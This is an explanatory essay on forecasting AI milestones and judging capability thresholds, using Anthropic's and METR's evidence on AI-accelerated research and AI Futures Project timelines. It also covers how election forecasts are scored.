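Using a general measure as an intermediate step improved forecasts that started from release date. Few of the 38 systems were leaders when they came out, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

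Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and chatbot ratings to forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026. They projected 54% for systems with simple tools and 87% for systems with the best available setup. The gap is large because the setup strongly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's own simple tools and 62% with the best public setup. A forecast of a benchmark score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools and computing budget.

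In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, six points below the higher forecast and far above the lower one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for the growing amount of computing power that systems use while working on a problem.

This comparison is only a rough check on the projection, which was for ability at fixing software bugs, because two faults affect the benchmark's scores. First, some of its tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found this fault in at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The fitted curve assumed that scores could reach 100%, but a system that solved every problem correctly could still have scored well below that. Second, the audit found that leading models had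 seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up.

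## How is an AI capability threshold judged when the evidence disagrees?

Any projection of when AI will cross a threshold assumes that someone could tell if it already had. Without an official count like an election's, the developer usually has to judge from test scores, surveys and company records, which seldom measure the threshold directly.

Judging whether a system has crossed a threshold requires an estimate of its current level and a definition of the threshold. Forecasting when it will cross also requires a rate of progress. Any uncertainty about the current level therefore makes the projected date uncertain too.

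### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ties its safeguards to capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold concerns AI research and development (R&D), because AI that speeds up AI development could cause models to reach every other threshold sooner.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, gives two reasons for placing the model below this threshold. Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". "Sustained" presumably excludes a brief jump after one strong model, and "AI-attributable" excludes faster progress from hiring or extra computing power.

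Anthropic had applied similar tests to Claude Opus 5 in July, when it described the required acceleration as "dramatic". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold since the previous report, so judgments made months apart may not be about exactly the same event.

The table shows the main kinds of evidence on this question that became public in 2026. The card's summary includes only some of them.

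| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task tests | What a model can do by itself on difficult research tasks | Opus 5.5 level with or slightly above Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Staff polls | How much more productive employees think AI makes them | About 12 times, in October |
| Code output | Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 level |
| Capability index | How fast the company's new models improve on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate, in October |
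| Outside testing | Performance on five tasks chosen by an independent group | Consistent with Anthropic's determination, in September |

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, did outside testing of Opus 5.5 for the card and had access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The tasks included a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR did not design the work to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so even this evidence is a proxy.

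The card's summary assigns no weights to the different kinds of evidence. Anthropic judged that the model fell short on both tests and noted that the outside results were consistent with that judgment. This approach is reasonable when all the evidence agrees, but it doesn't show how to decide when one measure is above the threshold and another is below it.

Task tests can also miss the most likely way of crossing this threshold. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, so a model could double the pace of development without being able to replace a single researcher. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, which it said overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage and did not adequately support its conclusion.

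### Putting the measures on one scale

Averaging the numbers in the table would be meaningless, because they describe different quantities. The geometric mean of 12, 8 and 1.9 is 5.7, but that figure doesn't measure the speedup of anything at Anthropic. Each result first has to be converted into an estimate of the target quantity, which here is the pace of development across the whole company, much as Turner and colleagues adjusted medical studies.

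Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the source of the figure for code output. To convert it into a pace of research, a forecaster needs to know how much of the work consists of writing code. Suppose AI makes part of a project *k* times faster, and the rest, which takes a share *u* of the original time, stays the same. Then

overall speed-up = 1/(*u* + (1 − *u*)/*k*)

| Speed-up of the assisted work | Half of the original time unaffected | 30% of the original time unaffected |
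|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.60 | 2.11 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.58 |
| 12 times | 1.85 | 2.79 |

If half of the time goes on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run, the overall speed-up can never reach two. If that share is 30%, even the lowest row gives a speed-up above two. The unaffected share therefore determines whether the company is over the threshold, and a more precise figure for code output wouldn't help.

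Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large rise in code output can accompany a much smaller rise in research productivity. He reasons that when code takes less effort to produce, engineers write more of it for less valuable purposes, such as testing ideas they would previously have skipped. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The polls, which were informal votes on the messaging service Slack, also rely on employees' guesses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers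 and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as a gain in the whole company's pace.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the framing and level of detail of the questions, and said it was difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions at all.

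### What changed when outsiders saw more of the data

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

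The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

The next table combines the two estimates on the assumption that AI is responsible for a given share of the progress above the old rate. If total progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI's share is 80%, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

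| Share due to AI | Total of 1.5 | Total of 1.9 | Total of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.80 |

On the central estimates, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace. But AI's part would reach two if the total were 2.25 instead of 1.9, and 2.25 is well within the interval. Anthropic's statement that its measures did not show a doubling was therefore compatible with a substantial chance that one had occurred.

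People who knew the evidence well disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

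Some of the disagreement comes from which models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A forecaster who sees only public models is measuring the company's earlier progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

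The index may also exaggerate the improvement in real ability because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow too, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. These doubts help explain why METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the index's statistical interval. METR calls its overall conclusions subjective, so they rest on judgement rather than a formula that others could rerun.

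Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

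### Feeling faster and being faster

The best evidence that self-reports can be wrong about AI comes from a randomised trial by METR in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces Becker and colleagues' summary of the trial. They recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

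| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it (0.84 times the normal speed), but the developers believed that it had taken about 80 (1.25 times the normal speed). Doing the tasks barely corrected their expectations. Perhaps waiting for a tool to produce code feels easier than writing it, and people judge time partly by effort.

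The trial measured the 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools, among developers who already knew their projects extremely well. The models in use at Anthropic in late 2026 are far stronger, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how they affect speed. The finding about self-reports is more likely to still hold, because it concerns how people judge their own speed. But one trial with 16 developers isn't enough to calculate a correction factor for Anthropic's surveys.

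METR's estimate changed direction when it collected newer data. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, cites a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times from this work. METR thought these figures were probably too low because developers who found AI very useful were less willing to take part.

This is the same selection problem that affects opinion polls, and randomisation doesn't solve it. Suppose half of all developers work 1.1 times as fast with AI and the other half twice as fast. The geometric mean speedup is 1.48. If the developers who benefit most are only a fifth as likely as the others to join a study that sometimes forbids AI, the mean among participants is 1.22. The trial would correctly measure the effect on its participants but understate the effect on developers in general.

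Active Site's laboratory trial, in which slightly fewer novices succeeded with LLMs than without, is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The success rates were 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, which is about four people and five people. Numbers this small are compatible with LLMs having any effect from a large reduction in the success rate to almost tripling it.

The researchers later pooled the results of the individual tasks to get more information from the same trial. They estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore showed neither that LLMs helped nor that they made no difference. Someone deciding on safeguards has to choose how to act on a result like this.

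### What "cannot rule out" means

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On September 1, it named Astra its first model at that level. The August statement applied a standard under which serious doubt is enough to justify precautions, and did not claim that Astra had probably reached the level.

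The Opus 5.5 card has the opposite default, at least for research acceleration, because it describes what the measures "do not show". Suppose two developers each think there is a 30% chance their model has crossed a threshold. One asks whether the evidence shows a crossing, the other asks whether it rules one out, and both conclude that it doesn't, so they label the same belief differently.

Expected costs provide a rule for choosing between these defaults. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a real crossing, and *F* the cost of unnecessary precautions. Treating the threshold as crossed is cheaper on average if

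*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Take precautions if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 20 times as large | 5% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

If missing a crossing would do 20 times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions, a developer should take precautions when there is a 6% probability that its model has crossed the threshold, even though the model probably has not. A precautionary classification shows only that the developer thought the probability was above its cut-off. A forecaster who treated every such classification as a confirmed crossing would overestimate how fast AI was progressing.

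The rule also determines how strong reassuring evidence has to be. Suppose the probability of a crossing is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. To bring the probability below the 5% cut-off, a test result would have to be more than eight times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. A result only twice as likely would lower the probability to 18%, so the precautions should stay in place.

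This simple form of the rule is correct only if precautions prevent all the harm. If they prevent half of it, *M* should include only that half, and the cut-off in the example rises from 5% to 9%. A developer bears the losses from a delayed release, while the public suffers most of the damage from a missed cyber threat. If the developer counts only a fifth of that damage, its cut-off will be 20%, whereas the public would prefer 5%. Two honest organisations with the same evidence can therefore reach different classifications.

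Without such a cut-off, "cannot rule out" is a poor rule because, taken literally, it applies to almost any model. Tests can rarely reduce a probability to zero. A developer that wants others to understand its decision should publish an approximate probability along with the label.

### Three ways to forecast a date

On August 16, 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecast of the "Automated Coder", the stage of AI development at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids the question of whether AI can do every task, but nobody can observe which a company would choose unless it faces that choice, so forecasters need indicators.

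The group's model had relied on METR's time horizons. In their update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added estimates based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. All three measures are proxies for coding ability, and each needs its own estimate of the value at which the Automated Coder arrives.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every four months, they will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in May 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in July 2028. Nobody knows whether either would be enough to replace a company's engineers. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to the Automated Coder.

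The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in about 22 months instead of 30. On that assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A few past measurements can't distinguish this curve from a straight trend.

**Coding uplift.** The simpler version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of one means that AI provides no speed-up. The time remaining is then

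months = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. That requires log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The table shows the results for other starting values.

| Current uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
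| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The final uplift matters less than the uncertainty about the final time horizon. The group's full model has a median of 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by under four months. That is the main reason the group prefers this method.

The current uplift is much harder to establish. The value of 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's newer developer data, and 4 is the geometric mean in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. With a doubling time of 5 months, these two values give dates 20 months apart. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a judgement that gives some weight to both and to a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

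The doubling time also depends on staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The model in the later survey was unusually strong, and adjusting for that raised the estimate to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

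Comparing the two surveys is risky because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration had increased. But when uplift is close to one, small errors change the growth rate a lot. If the true value in the earlier survey was 1.1, uplift minus one grew thirtyfold and doubled every 1.4 months. If instead the later value should have been 2, uplift minus one grew fourfold and doubled every 3.5 months, before any adjustment for the strength of the model.

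The third method fits a curve to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend the curve and estimate what revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. If that were ten times the current figure, and revenue grew sixfold a year, the company would reach it in about 15 months.

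Revenue is easy to measure and hard to fake for long, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows how a revenue trend can mislead. Combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so part of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

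In effect, the combined growth rate changed because the mix of companies changed, as a polling average does when different firms publish polls. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's growth to slow and used a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. This seems sensible, but it makes the date depend on the forecasters' expectation about revenue as well as on the fitted curve.

### Does agreement between the three methods help?

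All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking, partly because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident in the forecast. The group combined the methods by taking a weighted arithmetic mean of their probability distributions, with the largest weight on coding uplift. This kind of average suits competing theories about which indicator is right.

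A mixture doesn't become more certain just because its parts agree. If three methods each give the same central date with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the mixture has the same date and standard deviation. Averaging three independent measurements would reduce the standard deviation to 0.9 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would fall only to 1.3 years, and the three methods would provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

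A high correlation is plausible. The three full forecasts use the same model of research progress and the same assumptions about growth in computing power, so an unexpected shortage of chips would make all of them too early. They also describe the same few companies and AI systems, and the same people chose their inputs, knowing the group's earlier forecasts. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

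The forecasters then adjusted the combined result using their own judgement. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier, because progress had been running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped write. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. An earlier model had put a similar milestone in December 2028 when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

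These adjustments are large compared with the effect of many of the inputs, and there is no record of outcomes to show whose judgement deserves more weight. The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, because of new measurements and revised estimates. The August update made it only slightly earlier.

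The dates also assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. A forecast of what will happen has to allow for regulation, deliberate pauses and other delays. If Halstead's 60% applies at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce it to 20%, the overall chance by January 2030 is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

Critics doubt that these indicators reflect progress in research. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and interpreted OpenAI's models' results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, coding output and revenue could keep growing for some time without AI becoming much better at choosing and carrying out research. Kwa's argument about code being easy to produce also supports this doubt, as does METR's finding that staff estimates of acceleration in polls are far higher than the measured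 acceleration.

METR's November assessment weakens the strongest version of this criticism. It found faster progress in the capability index, which doesn't depend on staff's estimates of their own productivity. It also found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop progress within 12 months, though METR was not confident about this. Because the index covers the well-specified tasks on which AI does best, Naam's objection still applies to open-ended research. A forecaster could account for it by adding a fourth possibility to the mixture, in which coding keeps improving but the Automated Coder arrives much later because engineers' remaining work is hard to automate.

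### Following indicators instead of naming a date

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for the research organisation RAND, argue that planners should use forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for, rather than plan around a single date. Their model is defence planning, where governments prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on its probability. They add that officials often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a figure such as 20% how their decisions would change it.

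The review recommends deciding in advance which observations would make planners revise their assumptions, rather than naming a date. Its examples include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Different decisions can have different triggers, so planners might adjust safeguards in response to test results but change employment policy only after the labour market changes.

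This approach needs frequent measurement. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if major changes arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest tracking several imperfect indicators together, including time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. They regard the acceleration of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

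Language models wrote most of the review's first draft under human direction, and no trial has tested its argument that indicators help with planning. But the argument is sound on timing. If a safeguard takes six months to introduce, an indicator that gives a year's warning is useful even if nobody knows whether that year will begin in 2027 or 2030.

Using indicators still requires judging thresholds, because each indicator's trigger is itself a threshold. To tell whether half of AI research has been automated, for example, someone has to define research, divide it into parts and decide whether a person or an AI did each one. thezvi quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. That projection uses Anthropic's own data, and "leading" research may not mean substantially automating it.

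A single noisy reading can also cause a trigger to fire too early or too late. Suppose the trigger is a doubling of the pace of research, and measurements have a typical error of about 16%, similar to the uncertainty in METR's index estimate. The chance of a false alarm is 8% if the true acceleration is 1.6 times, and the chance of missing a real doubling is 13% if it is 2.4 times. Requiring two readings in a row would reduce false alarms but add delay, and it would do little about an error that both readings share.

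Planners should therefore consider how harmful each mistake would be when they set the trigger. If a late response would be much worse than an unnecessary one, they can set the trigger below the level that worries them, for example at 1.5 times instead of 2. They can also respond to an early trigger with mild measures, such as more frequent testing or access for outside evaluators, and save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

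Developers have the best data for such monitoring but also a reason to present it favourably, since crossing a trigger could delay a product. Sarma and colleagues add that no company wants to be the only one to share these measurements. They suggest common standards for reporting in the same format, possibly with government help. Outside researchers had unusually broad access at Anthropic for 11 weeks, but their estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3, so deciding whether a trigger set at 2 had been crossed would have required a judgement call.

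## How can forecasts of one-off events be checked?

Planners can compare each forecaster's probability with what happened, but one event provides only one comparison. To decide whose forecasts to trust, they also have to look at other forecasts by the same people or model, and use checks that don't need the event to have happened.

### Scoring a probability

The most common scores are the two from the comparison of pooling rules. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0, they are:

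Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance but states *p*. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*². Its slope is 2*p* − 1.4, so the score is lowest when *p* is 70%. The simple gap between *p* and the outcome lacks this property. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which keeps falling as *p* rises, so this forecaster would get the best expected score by stating 100%.

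A forecaster who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.21. A score of 0 requires being both certain and right every time, although Morris writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. Brier scores are comparable only between people who forecast the same events, because a score of 0.03 could come from great skill or from forecasting safe seats.

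### What one result can show

Before Democrats won the Senate in 2026, Silver Bulletin gave them an 82% chance and The Economist gave them 52%. The result was about 1.6 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under The Economist's (0.82/0.52). If one of the two probabilities was right, and we initially considered each equally likely to be the right one, the odds are now about 1.6 to 1 in favour of Silver Bulletin's, which is a probability of about 61%. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two log scores, so comparing log scores is a way of adding up evidence.

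If Republicans had kept the Senate, the result would have favoured The Economist by 0.48/0.18, or 2.7 to 1. Unexpected results are stronger evidence than expected ones, but a good forecaster doesn't see many of them. If the chance really was 82%, and Silver Bulletin and The Economist repeated their forecasts over a series of independent elections, it would typically take about 15 elections to become 95% sure that Silver Bulletin was right, or 30 years at one election every two years. Silver Bulletin's 82% and FiftyPlusOne's 79% are so close that the Senate result raises the probability that Silver Bulletin was the one that was right only from 50% to 51%.

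In August 2026, a candidate named Hong lost in Wisconsin after Kalshi, a prediction market exchange, had put Hong's chance of winning at 95%. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Kalshi's founders replied, "5% is not 0%." That is true, but the upset is still evidence against the 95% forecast, because it was eight times as likely under a rival forecast that gave Hong 60%. But critics picked this market because it had failed, and even a perfectly calibrated exchange would have about 50 upsets among a thousand markets with a 95% favourite.

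### How many elections would it take?

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it takes to tell a good forecaster from a poor one by their records. They first compared a pundit who flips a coin with a forecaster who has a fixed probability of picking the right winner. They treated elections as independent and found how many it takes before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more of them correctly than the pundit.

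| How often the forecaster picks the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

After one election, the 75% forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the other, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied.

They then graded probabilities with the Brier score. In this test the favourite has an 89% chance of winning, and an "oracle" always forecasts 89%. The oracle needs 28 years to pull reliably ahead of someone who always says 50%, 204 years against someone who says 75%, and 2,588 years against someone who says 85%. The last takes so long because the oracle scores better only if favourites win more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and chance can easily keep the observed rate below that for centuries.

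Grimmer and colleagues report identical results for the average absolute gap. But by their own formula, three elections would be enough on that measure, because it gives the higher probability a better score whenever favourites win more than half the time. This flaw makes it an improper score, and it doesn't affect their Brier results.

Their last test used whole electoral maps. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, used it to simulate thousands of years of elections, and counted how many it would take to show that the model was better than four rivals.

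| Rival forecast | Elections needed, scoring state probabilities | Elections needed, scoring the error in national electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast | 14 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | More than 1,000 |
| PredictIt, a prediction market | 22 | 44 |

Detecting even a forecaster who reissued the 2016 forecast at every election would take 56 years. It would probably take longer in real elections, because politics and polling change over time. These results don't show that any of the rivals was worse than FiveThirtyEight's model, because the analysis assumed that model was correct.

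Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that nobody can choose between reasonable forecasts from their record alone, but disagreed that it takes decades to tell a good forecast from a coin flip. The calculation behind that estimate counts only who won, but models also predict the margin. A coin flip would have been a ridiculous forecast in 1984 or 1996, when information available before the election pointed to a clear winner. Morris, replying in the same post, also wanted forecasters graded on vote share. He suggested comparing them with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, a harder test than the coin-flipping pundit.

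Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would still need 48 years to stand out, and longer when compared with a pundit who recognises the obvious races. They also argued that a model can be useful for research even if its probabilities are not trustworthy.

A small calculation suggests that both sides are largely right. Grading on margins exposes a useless forecast fairly quickly but rarely settles which of two good ones is better. Suppose election margins vary around zero with a standard deviation of six points, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of three. The forecaster picks the winner 83% of the time and needs about 13 elections to beat the coin flipper reliably. If graded on margins, the same forecaster needs only six elections to reliably beat someone who always predicts a tie. But even with margins, it would take about 40 elections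 to tell apart two serious forecasters whose typical errors are 3 and 3.5 points, if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Grimmer and colleagues found that forecasts based on polls had smaller errors than forecasts based on fundamentals in the 2008 and 2012 U.S. presidential elections, and larger errors in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the average error was 0.9 points of the two-party vote for forecasts based on polls and 1.0 points for those based on fundamentals.

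### Why hundreds of races are not hundreds of tests

Congressional forecasters seem to have a way around the shortage, since each midterm provides 470 results at once. Grimmer and colleagues give the formula that shows why this helps less than it appears to. If *N* races are forecast in each of *T* elections, and correct calls in the same year have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of measured accuracy = *σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) + *σ*²*ρ*/*T*

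Here *σ*² is the variance of a single call. Adding races shrinks only the first term, so reducing the second takes more elections. With a correlation of 0.05, 470 races in one year are worth about 19 independent ones, and no number of races could be worth more than 20. The same limit applies to averaging polls with a shared error.

Polling errors in different races can be strongly connected, as they were in the midterms. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) compared Silver Bulletin's final polling averages with provisional results in 12 contested Senate races. The averages underestimated the Democrat in all 12. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to favor either party, all 12 would go the same way in about one election in 2,000.

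A polling miss shared across races also distorts rankings, because forecasters who happened to lean the right way get better scores. Suppose ten races are even before a national polling miss, and Democrats then win nine. A forecaster who gave them 50% in each race has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who gave them 70% scores 0.13. If the miss had gone the other way and Democrats had won only one, the second forecaster would have scored 0.45. Over both kinds of year, the forecaster who said 50% does better, but nobody could tell that from 2026 alone.

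### Who forecast the 2026 midterms best?

Two days after the election, Morris compared the accuracy of his FiftyPlusOne model with that of other models, race raters and markets. The table shows some of the final chances he lists for a Democratic majority.

| Forecaster | House | Senate | Brier score, Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | 0.032 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.043 |
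| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | about 93% | 52% | 0.23 |

FiftyPlusOne came first for the House, but the probability it gave the actual result, 98%, was only 1.17 times the lowest, Decision Desk HQ's 84%. Morris himself says very small modelling differences could have put any of the forecasters first.

He also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August 1. Because Democrats won, the forecast that gave them the higher probability scored better, and that was FiftyPlusOne's every day. The 95 days therefore amount to one test for each chamber, and the same national swing decided both.

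The New York Times, which is not one of the forecasters in the table, published its own analysis on November 6. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the Times's main finding that markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, but did better near Election Day, as polls and forecasts became outdated. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) adds that the analysis covered individual races over the last 90 days. Morris says FiftyPlusOne had the best record over the whole period, although the markets were ahead in individual races in the final days. He has an interest in this result, but the scores he published came from the Times.

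Grading forecasts for individual races is more informative than grading forecasts for two chambers, because it also tests whether a forecaster knew which seats were safer. But the races all come from one year, when leaning towards Democrats made forecasts more accurate almost everywhere.

Kalshi chose measures that suit it. *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races. But most races are not competitive, so such figures are little guide to accuracy in close contests, as Joshua Clinton pointed out before the vote in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If 430 of the 487 races were never in doubt, the markets were right in 49 of the other 57, or 86%. A count of correct calls also ignores how confident each forecast was. *Prediction markets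 get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of the election Kalshi and Polymarket gave Darline Graham a 70% chance of winning in South Carolina. She lost, and the count records one miss, as it would have if the markets had given her a 51% chance.

A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on when the forecast was made. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) reports Kalshi's claim that it was 75% more accurate than polling models in close races at 9 a.m. on Election Day, when markets had their greatest advantage. Three months earlier, Kalshi's favourites included candidates who went on to lose four Senate races, three races for governor and 25 House races.

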